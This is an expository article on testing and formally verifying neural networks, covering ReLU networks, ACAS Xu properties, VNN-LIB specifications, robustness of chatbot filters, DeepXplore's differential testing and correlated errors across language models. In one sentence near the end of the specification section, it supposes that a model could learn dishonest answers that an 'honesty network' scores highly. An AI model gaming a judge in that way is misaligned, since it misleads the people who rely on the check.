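# Testing and formal verification of deep neural networks

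## Testing and proving: what each can say about a neural network

Testing and formal verification are two ways to check whether a deep neural network does what its users need. A tester runs the network on chosen inputs and looks at the outputs. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, usually constructed by a program called a verifier, that covers every input in some region at once. Both methods developed alongside ordinary software. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces program proof back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer.

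Two 2017 papers shaped much of the later work on testing and verifying neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searched for failures by comparing networks with one another, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a constraint solver to prove properties of networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) points out that testing needs less computation than proof and so can handle larger networks. However, testing doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof does.

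### What a network computes

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a list of numbers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the distance and speed of another aircraft. Every neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through an activation function. If x is the list of values in one layer and the activation function is ReLU, the next layer holds ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. The last layer usually skips the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, and running the trained network takes only arithmetic.

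The activation function in that formula, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is max(0, z). It passes a positive value unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative value with zero (the neuron is "off"). ReLUs let the network compute nonlinear functions. Without an activation function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

ReLUs also make the network piecewise linear. An input's activation pattern records which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. For all inputs that share a pattern, each neuron that is on passes its sum along unchanged and each neuron that is off contributes zero, so only weighted sums and constants remain. The network is therefore linear within each pattern (strictly, affine, since there may be a constant term). The whole network consists of flat pieces joined along creases, with one piece for each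 pattern that occurs. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns, which is the main reason proofs take so much computation.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Call it the example network:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1.

Suppose it raises an alarm when f exceeds 1.5. At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1, so both neurons are on and f(1, 0) = 1 + 1 = 2, which raises an alarm. At (−0.5, 0), both sums equal −0.5, so both neurons are off and f(−0.5, 0) = 0. The two neurons have four on/off patterns in all (a sum of exactly zero counts as on here, which doesn't affect the output).

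| Neuron for x1 + x2 | Neuron for x1 − x2 | Where in the square | f on that piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 2·x1 |
| on | off | x2 ≥ −x1 and x2 > x1 | x1 + x2 |
| off | on | x2 < −x1 and x2 ≤ x1 | x1 − x2 |
| off | off | x1 < x2 < −x1 | 0 |

None of the four expressions can exceed 2 while both inputs stay between −1 and 1, and f equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1, so the true maximum is 2. Therefore "f ≤ 2.5 everywhere on the square" is true and "f ≤ 1.5 everywhere on the square" is false. This argument by cases is a small formal proof, but nobody could write out the table of cases for a network with hundreds of neurons.

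### Why ordinary testing fits a network badly

Ordinary code contains branches that a programmer can read ("if the balance is negative, refuse the payment"), and a sensible test set exercises each of them. A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, and the behaviour that matters depends on weights learned in training. Code coverage is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. In most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The nearest thing a network has to branches is its ReLUs, which switch on or off depending on the input, but no programmer wrote these switches and nobody can look up what a particular one is for.

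Another difficulty is specifying what the program should do. Turing could compare a factorial program with the definition of a factorial. Albarghouthi argues that nothing similar is realistic for a network that recognises cats, because there is no mathematical definition of a cat picture, which is why people use a network in the first place. People can write down only partial specifications, such as that making a particular photograph slightly brighter should not change its label.

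Without a full specification, a tester often cannot tell whether an output is right. Software engineers call whatever decides this a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys ways of automating oracles and defines the test oracle problem as the difficulty of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Where no automatic oracle exists, a human has to judge. For networks, that judgement is slow and sometimes hard even for experts. Pei and colleagues give the example of a malware detector, where a security professional will struggle to say whether a file is malicious without running it. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, still list the cost of correct labels among the main reasons traditional testing methods do not transfer directly to networks.

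The example network avoids the oracle problem because its condition is written down, so anyone can compare an output with 1.5. Where engineers can write such a condition, it serves as the oracle for testing and as the property a verifier tries to prove.

### What each outcome entitles one to believe

A property is a claim that every input in a stated region gives an output satisfying a stated condition. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes it as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", where X is the region and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Choosing X and Y well is a separate task. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. For example, the point (1, 0) is a counterexample to "f ≤ 1.5 on the square".

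| Outcome | What one may believe | On the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Failure found | The property is false | f(1, 0) = 2 refutes "f ≤ 1.5" |
| No failure found | The condition holds at the inputs tried | f(−0.5, 0) = 0 satisfies "f ≤ 1.5", which is false all the same |
| Proved | The condition holds at every input in the region, if the verifier is sound | "f ≤ 2.5" |
| Unknown | Nothing, either way | Possible even for "f ≤ 2.5", if the verifier's bounds are crude |

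A passed test shows that a property holds for one input, while a proof shows that it holds throughout a region. The difference matters more when failures are rare. The inputs that violate "f ≤ 1.5" fill about 14% of the square, so ten tests drawn uniformly at random have roughly a 22% chance of missing all of them. The claim that f stays below 1.99 is also false, but the inputs that violate it fill only 0.25% of the square, and a hundred random tests would miss them all about 78% of the time. This example has only two input variables, whereas a photograph has thousands. Random tests can support a statistical claim about how rare failures are among inputs drawn in the same way, but however many pass, they cannot show that there are no failures.

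A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or "violated"; Liu and colleagues also require that a complete verifier's "violated" answers be correct. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they work with an approximation that includes all the network's real behaviours and some impossible ones. In the example network, each neuron taken alone can reach 2, so a verifier that bounds the neurons separately and adds the results gets an upper bound of 4 and cannot prove that f ≤ 2.5.

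Such a verifier may also produce a "counterexample" that is valid for the approximation but not for the network. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore treat a negative verdict as provisional until it is checked by running the actual network on the proposed input. There is no such quick check for a verdict of "proved", so an unsound verifier, which can give that verdict wrongly, is more dangerous than one that only produces false counterexamples.

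The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct "proved" or "violated" earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and can then report that no violation exists. In SobolBox's own description, this verdict is "high-confidence but unsound", so it belongs in the second row of the table, "no failure found".

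### Five families of methods

The methods check different things. Differential testing checks whether two or more networks trained for the same task disagree on some input, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Mutation testing checks whether the test set would expose a small fault planted on purpose in the network or its training program. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") starts from a real run and uses a constraint solver to find an input that would switch a chosen neuron or produce a different activation pattern. SMT-based verification determines whether any input in the region breaks the condition. It is named after satisfiability modulo theories, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Abstract interpretation computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs. Albarghouthi describes it as executing the network on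 an infinite set of inputs at once.

### The recurring real case: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells an aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn to avoid another (the "intruder"). Its designers computed the best advice in advance for a huge grid of situations and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that even after heavy thinning, the table had 120 million grid points and took more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold.

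Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to a network: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. The other two select which network to use: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons (300 in all) and five outputs, one score per advisory: clear of conflict (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

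Katz and colleagues chose these networks because earlier evidence for the system came from 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judged insufficient to prove that no faulty behaviour exists between the simulated points. They proved one property, on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. For another property they found a real counterexample, an input on which a network was inconsistent with the table. The networks have been a standard benchmark ever since. The 2025 competition included 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The original runs had taken anywhere from seconds to days.

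The ACAS Xu networks are only a benchmark. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operational system relies on certified tables. The open-source relatives HCAS and VCAS, which serve as the test case in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), are also proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables and found that they agreed on 92–99% of the states where the right advice is to do nothing, but on only 57–70% of the states that call for a turn. Part of this gap may come from comparing the networks with a table they were not trained on, since Boniol and colleagues' tables hold nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the table that Julian and colleagues compressed holds 120 million points in total. Julian and colleagues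 reported 90–94% agreement on turning advisories.

A proof about one of these networks covers only a single piece of advice, but the advice is updated every second during a flight. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters using assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions to possible starting positions, and usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advice turned it back into that path.

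Random simulation did much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters each in which the vertical separation was also running out, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. So at least 93 of the batches contained no collisions, even though the system can collide.

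## Writing the property as a region of inputs and a condition on outputs

Verifiers work on the negation of a property. To check that every input in a region X gives an output in Y, a verifier determines whether any input in X gives an output outside Y. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification in the competition therefore defines a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that this definition is unsatisfiable, meaning that no input fits it.

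For the example network, the property "f ≤ 1.5 everywhere on the square" becomes this query:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, f(x1, x2) > 1.5

The point (1, 0) satisfies all the constraints, but no point does if the last constraint is f > 2.5. The property "f ≤ 2" is true, but an engineer who writes its negation as f ≥ 2 instead of f > 2 will get (1, 0) back as a false counterexample, because f equals 2 there.

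Negation also turns "and" into "or". If a condition has several parts that must all hold, a counterexample needs to break only one of them, so the query must list every way of breaking the condition. A query that omits one tests a weaker property, and a verdict of "proved" does not reveal the omission.

### An ACAS Xu property in full

Property 1, about a distant and much slower intruder, is the one that Katz and colleagues proved for most of the ACAS Xu networks. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the exact limits, with distance in feet and speeds in feet per second:

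| Quantity | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | at least 55,947.691 |
| Angle to the intruder | any |
| Intruder's relative heading | any |
| Ownship's speed | at least 1,145 |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 |
| Condition on the output | score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 |

The query keeps the five input constraints and replaces the condition with "score for 'clear of conflict' greater than 1,500".

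The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so property 1 does not imply that the aircraft is told to do nothing. A "clear of conflict" score of 1,400 satisfies the property even if all four turns score lower. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) includes two other conditions for the same kind of encounter. Property 2 is that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, and its negation is that this score is at least as high as each of the other four. Property 12 is that "clear of conflict" always has the lowest score, so it is the only one of the three that determines which advisory the aircraft gets. Its negation is that at least one of the other four scores is lower.

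### Local robustness

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness: small changes to a given input x0 do not change its label. Let c be the label of x0 and let f_j(x) be the score for label j, with the highest score winning. The property is then:

for every x such that |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for all i, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for all j ≠ c

The radius ε is the most that any single input number may change, so the region is a box centred on x0 with sides of length 2ε. The query consists of the box and a list of alternatives, one for each wrong label: "f_1(x) ≥ f_c(x), or f_2(x) ≥ f_c(x), or …".

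Other measures of distance give regions of other shapes. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives a robustness property for ACAS Xu around the rescaled input (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). The region's radius of 0.28 limits the sum of the changes to all five inputs, so the more one input changes, the less the others can change.

In the example network, the input (0.5, 0) gives f = 1 and no alarm. The network is locally robust there up to ε = 0.25, because f equals 2·x1 throughout that box and so never exceeds 1.5. At ε = 0.3 the box includes (0.8, 0), where f = 1.6 and the alarm sounds. This is not necessarily a fault, since any alarm has a boundary, and inputs close to it will fail the property at almost any radius. Similarly, *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that experts on ACAS Xu looked at inputs where a small change altered the system's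 advice and considered them border cases of little importance.

### Choosing the region and the condition

The simplest regions for images are boxes of pixel values. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a radius of ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Another varies anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values of a large image network. Choosing the radius is a judgement call, because a requirement such as "recognise traffic signs reliably" does not determine a number. The traffic-sign benchmark tries five different radii.

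Real disturbances rarely change each pixel independently. The MetaRoom benchmark models a camera that shifts or turns slightly in a room. It uses the lowest and highest value of each pixel across the camera's possible views as the bounds of a box. The box contains all of those views, but also many combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. The movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees.

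A generator network can describe image changes more accurately. The distribution-shift benchmark joins a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generator takes a fixed image and a list of numbers describing a distortion, here a slant, and draws the distorted image. The region is a ball in the space of these numbers, and the condition is that the classifier still gives the right digit. A proof covers every image the generator can draw from that ball, but if the generator draws slanted digits badly, those images won't match real slanted digits.

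Some properties specify the direction in which an output should change. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. One property of these networks is monotonicity, which requires the estimate to change in the expected direction when certain readings shift in a given direction by between 5% and 20%. Each query starts from one known set of readings, whose output is a fixed number, so the query needs only one copy of the network. Monotonicity over all pairs of inputs is harder to express. If the output should rise with the input, a counterexample is a pair x ≤ x′ with f(x) > f(x′), so the query must include two copies of the network.

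For a network that controls a machine, the property usually has to cover behavior over time. One benchmark has a controller for a simulated quadrotor and a second learned function V, called a Lyapunov function. V is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, so if every step lowers V, the quadrotor settles at the target. The input regions are random rings of states x where c1 < V(x) < c2. A small ReLU network trained to approximate the real dynamics computes the quadrotor's motion, so the proof applies to the approximation.

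The cersyve benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the region for each is the whole bounded state space. A network called a safety certificate marks some states as safe. The condition requires that every marked state obey the safety constraints and that the system move from every marked state to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state then stays safe indefinitely, provided the model of its motion is accurate.

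Engineers without a certificate can instead chain together copies of the controller and the dynamics, one of each per time step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses such chains to verify that every starting state eventually reaches a goal region and that no state along the way is unsafe. These proofs cover a fixed number of steps.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

A query normally comes in two files. The network is in ONNX, a general format for trained models that stores the weights and the graph of operations. The region and the negated condition are in VNN-LIB, a text format based on the language used by SMT solvers. After a line giving the version, the query for "f ≤ 1.5" on the example network looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

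```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

Version 1.0 had only the assertions, and it assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it also had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants, and no way to specify what kind of numbers a verifier should use. Benchmark designers often got around its limits by changing the network. To express a condition comparing outputs with inputs, for instance, one team added a connection that copied the inputs into the output layer. Roy and colleagues object that engineers who merge models this way verify a different file from the ones they deploy.

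Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers, announced version 2.0 on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, on 14 December 2025. A query can now involve several networks, or several copies of the same one, which makes general monotonicity straightforward to write. Because the copies are known to be identical, the verifier can reuse results about one for the others. Queries can also constrain values inside the network, such as the encoding in the middle of an encoder–decoder.

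Version 2.0 also has a type system. The type "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. Roy and colleagues define the mathematical meaning of every query and have checked the standard's consistency in the proof assistant Agda. ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so Roy and colleagues list what such a definition must supply, with the details to be filled in for each ONNX version.

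Adoption has been quick. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification, though tools used version 1.0 instead when they did not support a feature in the newer one.

### When the proof succeeds and the specification fails

A correct proof can still be of little use if the region is badly chosen. The region may be too small. For example, ACAS Xu property 3, which concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching, covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and angles within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. A region may also contain hardly any inputs that occur in practice, or leave out the ones that cause harm.

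The safeNLP benchmark shows how these problems arise with language. One of its two chatbot filters recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a human, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space (an embedding), and a small ReLU network classifies the point. The verifier checks only the ReLU network. For each sentence, the input region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its generated rewordings, and the property is that the network gives every point in the box the right label.

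Most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any sentence, and the embedding cannot be inverted to find out which sentences a box contains. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this the embedding gap. The paper measures it by generating 11,209 rewordings of medical queries and counting how many fall inside at least one box. The table gives the results for one network and one verifier.

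| Region around each medical query | Regions proved | Rewordings inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 10 (0.09%) |
| Cube with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 3,194 (28.49%) |
| Box around generated rewordings | 50.09% | 3,222 (28.74%) |

The smallest cubes have a very high proof rate but cover almost no language. In 30 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.1 has a volume of 10^−30, while one with sides of 0.01 has a volume of 10^−60, so making the sides ten times shorter removes nearly all of the volume. Boxes built from rewordings do much better, and Casadio and colleagues proved 88.41% of them using special training and a stronger verifier. However, the last column counts rewordings in all the regions, including those where the proof failed, and programs rather than users wrote the rewordings. Even so, over 70% of the rewordings fell outside every box. The network may classify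 those correctly, but the proofs don't guarantee it, so they don't rule out a medical query slipping past the filter, which is the failure the filter is meant to prevent.

A box can also contain sentences that belong to the other class. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If its point lies in the box, a proof that the network gives the whole box the original label also proves that it misclassifies the rewording. The researchers consider this error tolerable in a filter meant to be cautious. People also find it hard to tell whether a rewording keeps the original label. Two annotators compared 290 sentences with their rewordings, and their agreement was below the satisfactory level.

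One way to avoid empty regions is to replace boxes with finite lists of edits to a sentence, as *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does. Some of the edits preserve the sentence's meaning and others change it. The certificate shows that every meaning-changing edit on the list moves the embedding further than any meaning-preserving one. The guarantee applies to actual sentences, but covers only the listed edits.

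### Requirements nobody can yet write down

Some requirements have no accepted formal statement, including "the answer is honest", "the advice is not harmful" and "the summary is faithful to the document". For honesty, the inputs would be all the questions a user might ask, and the condition would have to separate honest answers from dishonest ones using only the numbers the network computes. But an honest answer depends on what the model has grounds to believe and on how a reader will understand its words, and nobody has a formula for either. Even "these two sentences mean the same" has no precise definition, as Casadio and colleagues point out.

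A property can also use a second network to judge the output. Another competition benchmark does this for a generator that draws a vehicle at a requested distance. Since no formula over pixels defines how far away a vehicle looks, the second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, which is weaker than showing that the picture is right. A proof that a model's answers always get a high score from an "honesty network" would have the same weakness, and the model might even have learned to produce dishonest answers that the network scores highly.

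Every method that proves a property, whether by constraint solving, bounding the outputs or reasoning about a smaller network, needs a written condition on the outputs before it can start, as does any test that uses such a condition as its oracle. Faster solvers and tighter bounds do not help engineers write that condition. Where nobody can supply one, engineers can only compare the outputs of different models or have people judge individual answers.

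## Finding failures by comparing two or more networks

Differential testing gives several systems built for the same task the same input and compares their outputs. If the input has only one right answer, a disagreement means at least one system is wrong, so testers can find errors without a test oracle to supply that answer. Software engineers used the method on C compilers and other programs with several independent versions before Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. Their tool, DeepXplore, changes an input step by step until the networks disagree.

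### How DeepXplore searches

DeepXplore needs at least two trained networks and a supply of unlabelled inputs, called seeds. It works as follows:

1. Take a seed that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network, j, at random. The aim is to make this network abandon c while the others keep it.
3. Pick a neuron, n, that no test so far has activated.
4. Calculate how a small change to each input number would affect the objective below. The list of these effects is the gradient.
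5. Adjust the gradient so that the change is realistic, and move the input a small step in that direction.
6. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the input and go to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The objective, which the search tries to make as large as possible, is:

(sum of F_k(x)[c] over every network k except j) − λ1·F_j(x)[c] + λ2·f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms reward disagreement between the networks, and λ1 sets how strongly the search favors lowering network j's probability for class c. The last term rewards activating a previously inactive neuron, which is meant to make the tests more varied. DeepXplore follows gradients, as training does, but changes the input instead of the weights.

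Without the adjustment in step 5, the search could produce images that no camera would take. For photographs, Pei and colleagues allowed the search only to brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, cover one small rectangle, or add tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, the search could add entries to the app's manifest file but not remove any, so the app kept working.

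### The example network and a second opinion

Suppose another team builds g(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1) for the same task as the example network f, with the same alarm threshold of 1.5. At (1, 0), both networks give 2 and raise the alarm. At (0.7, 0.9), f gives 1.6 and g gives 1.4, so only f raises the alarm.

A gradient search can find such a point from the seed (0.7, 0.75), where f = 1.45, g = 1.4 and neither alarm sounds. To trigger f's alarm but not g's, the search increases λ1·f − g (leaving out the neuron term). Around this seed f = x1 + x2 and g = 2·x1, so the gradient is (λ1 − 2, λ1). With λ1 = 2 the gradient is (0, 2), and a step of 0.05 times the gradient reaches (0.7, 0.85), where f = 1.55 and g is still 1.4. With λ1 = 1 the gradient is (−1, 1), which lowers g but leaves f at 1.45, so f's alarm never sounds.

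The search result also depends on the seed. The two networks behave identically around (0.7, 0), so a search that starts there either has no direction to follow or sets off both alarms at once.

### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks, using 2,000 seeds per run. They measured the times in the table on a laptop with a graphics card, using the best step size they tried.

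| Task | Disagreements found per network | Seconds to find the first |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827–1,968 | 0.19 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969–1,996 | 1.06 |
| Steering a car (Udacity) | 1,720–1,930 | 0.50 |
| Detecting malicious PDFs | 789–1,253 | 0.16 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 | 7.65 |

In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Pei and colleagues call all these results erroneous behaviours, although the tool detects disagreement between networks. The speed was remarkable for 2017, when verifiers could not handle networks of this size. ResNet50, one of the photograph classifiers, has 94,059 neurons by their count, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

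### Errors that the networks share

If every network makes the same mistake, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. In the example, suppose no alarm should sound anywhere on the square. Both networks wrongly raise an alarm on 12.5% of the square, and f alone does so on another 1.6%. Comparing them would expose one ninth of f's errors and none of g's.

Pei and colleagues acknowledged this limit but thought it unimportant in practice, because most networks are built and trained independently and are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But their own networks were not very independent. Their three networks for classifying digits, for example, came from one family of designs and learned from the same 60,000 images.

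Later evidence suggests that shared mistakes are common. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five network designs on the same collection of skin images. The number of images that all five got wrong was significantly higher than if each network's errors had fallen at random. Six experienced dermatologists also struggled with these images. Their agreement with the correct labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08, compared with 0.61 for images that all the networks got right. So part of the cause lies in the images, some of which were blurred, and a differently designed network would not remove that cause. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) likewise found that image classifiers made similar judgements even when trained on different sets of labels or built with different pretrained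 components.

How much a comparison misses depends on how often each network errs and how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work this out for true-or-false questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. (Suman Jana also worked on DeepXplore.) If the networks wrongly accept shares p1 and p2 of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

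p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

The table applies the formula to networks with error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Correlation ρ | False claims both accept | Better network's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

The middle value is an average from their experiments on 15 language models. They read each model's verdict on a claim either from its answer or with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values. When they used probes, disagreement exposed on average only 39% or 43% of the better reader's errors, depending on the type of probe.

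Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one type of probe, it cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose slightly. About half of the shared error would have occurred even if the errors had been independent, because each model was wrong fairly often. The accuracy of the second model therefore matters as well as its family.

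However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors on multiple-choice questions, even across different companies and designs. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

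Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper puts the typical range for people at only 0.1 to 0.3.

Testers can catch some shared errors by asking a question in two opposite ways. If two models both label "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72" as true, they share an error, and testers can detect it without knowing which claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues show that counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared error. The check misses errors when both models consistently label the false claim as true and the true claim as false.

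### Which network is wrong, if any

A disagreement does not identify the network at fault. At (0.7, 0.9), the outputs of f and g do not show whether the alarm should sound. With three or more networks, a tester can label the input by majority vote. Pei and colleagues labelled their generated digits this way, retrained the networks on them, and gained 1–3 percentage points more accuracy than with the same number of random or adversarial images.

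A vote fails when most of the networks share the error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 language models tested got wrong. A vote would have picked a wrong answer on all 160. Comparing the models' answers would still have flagged 159 of them, because all 37 models chose the same wrong answer on only one question.

Two systems can disagree without either being wrong, since two translations of a program into another language can differ and both be correct. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats disagreement between models as a reason to check further, and agreement as only weak evidence of correctness. In its code-migration tests, the first wrong translation that had gone unnoticed was found because a second model, being tried to save money, behaved differently on one unit of code.

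An input may also have no right answer. This is a particular risk for tools that generate new images, such as LATTE, from *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026). LATTE uses a generative network that can compress an image into a code and draw an image from a code. It starts with the code of a seed image, moves three tenths of the way towards the code of an image from another class, and draws the result. A test counts as a failure if two classifiers disagree about it.

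Out of 10,000 generated images per dataset, LATTE found 2,756 disagreements on handwritten digits, 4,726 on clothing and 4,991 on house numbers. The better of two rival tools found 718, 2,696 and 2,463. Generating and running each set took about 10 seconds, not counting the time to train the generative network.

These classifiers are 92–99% accurate on ordinary test images, so their disagreement on nearly half of the house numbers comes mostly from the kind of images LATTE generates. An image partway between a 3 and an 8 may not clearly be either. Moving further towards the other class produces more disagreements, but the images look less like the seed. Duan and colleagues chose three tenths as a compromise, using another network's image features to measure resemblance. This measure doesn't show which label, if any, is right for an image.

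### Finding a suitable second network

The method needs a second network for the same task, which may not exist for a specialised system. Another can be trained on the same data, but it is of little use if it is nearly identical to the first. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one image, but needed 257 steps on average when the sets differed by 10,000 images.

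Comparing networks that differ in a small, known way can be useful for diagnosis. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled as 1s. They generated images that the first classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

### Comparing language models to test a specification

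Language model developers write documents describing how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for faults in one of these documents, OpenAI's model spec. They reasoned that models trained to follow the same rules will behave differently where the rules conflict or are unclear.

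They generated over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They then calculated the standard deviation across models for each value and used the larger of the two as the disagreement score. A score of at least 1.5 counted as high, which guarantees that at least two models differ by 3 points or more.

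Three language models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the spec. The table shows majority verdicts on 1,000 requests of each kind, counting "ambiguous" as a failure.

| Requests | All five comply | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

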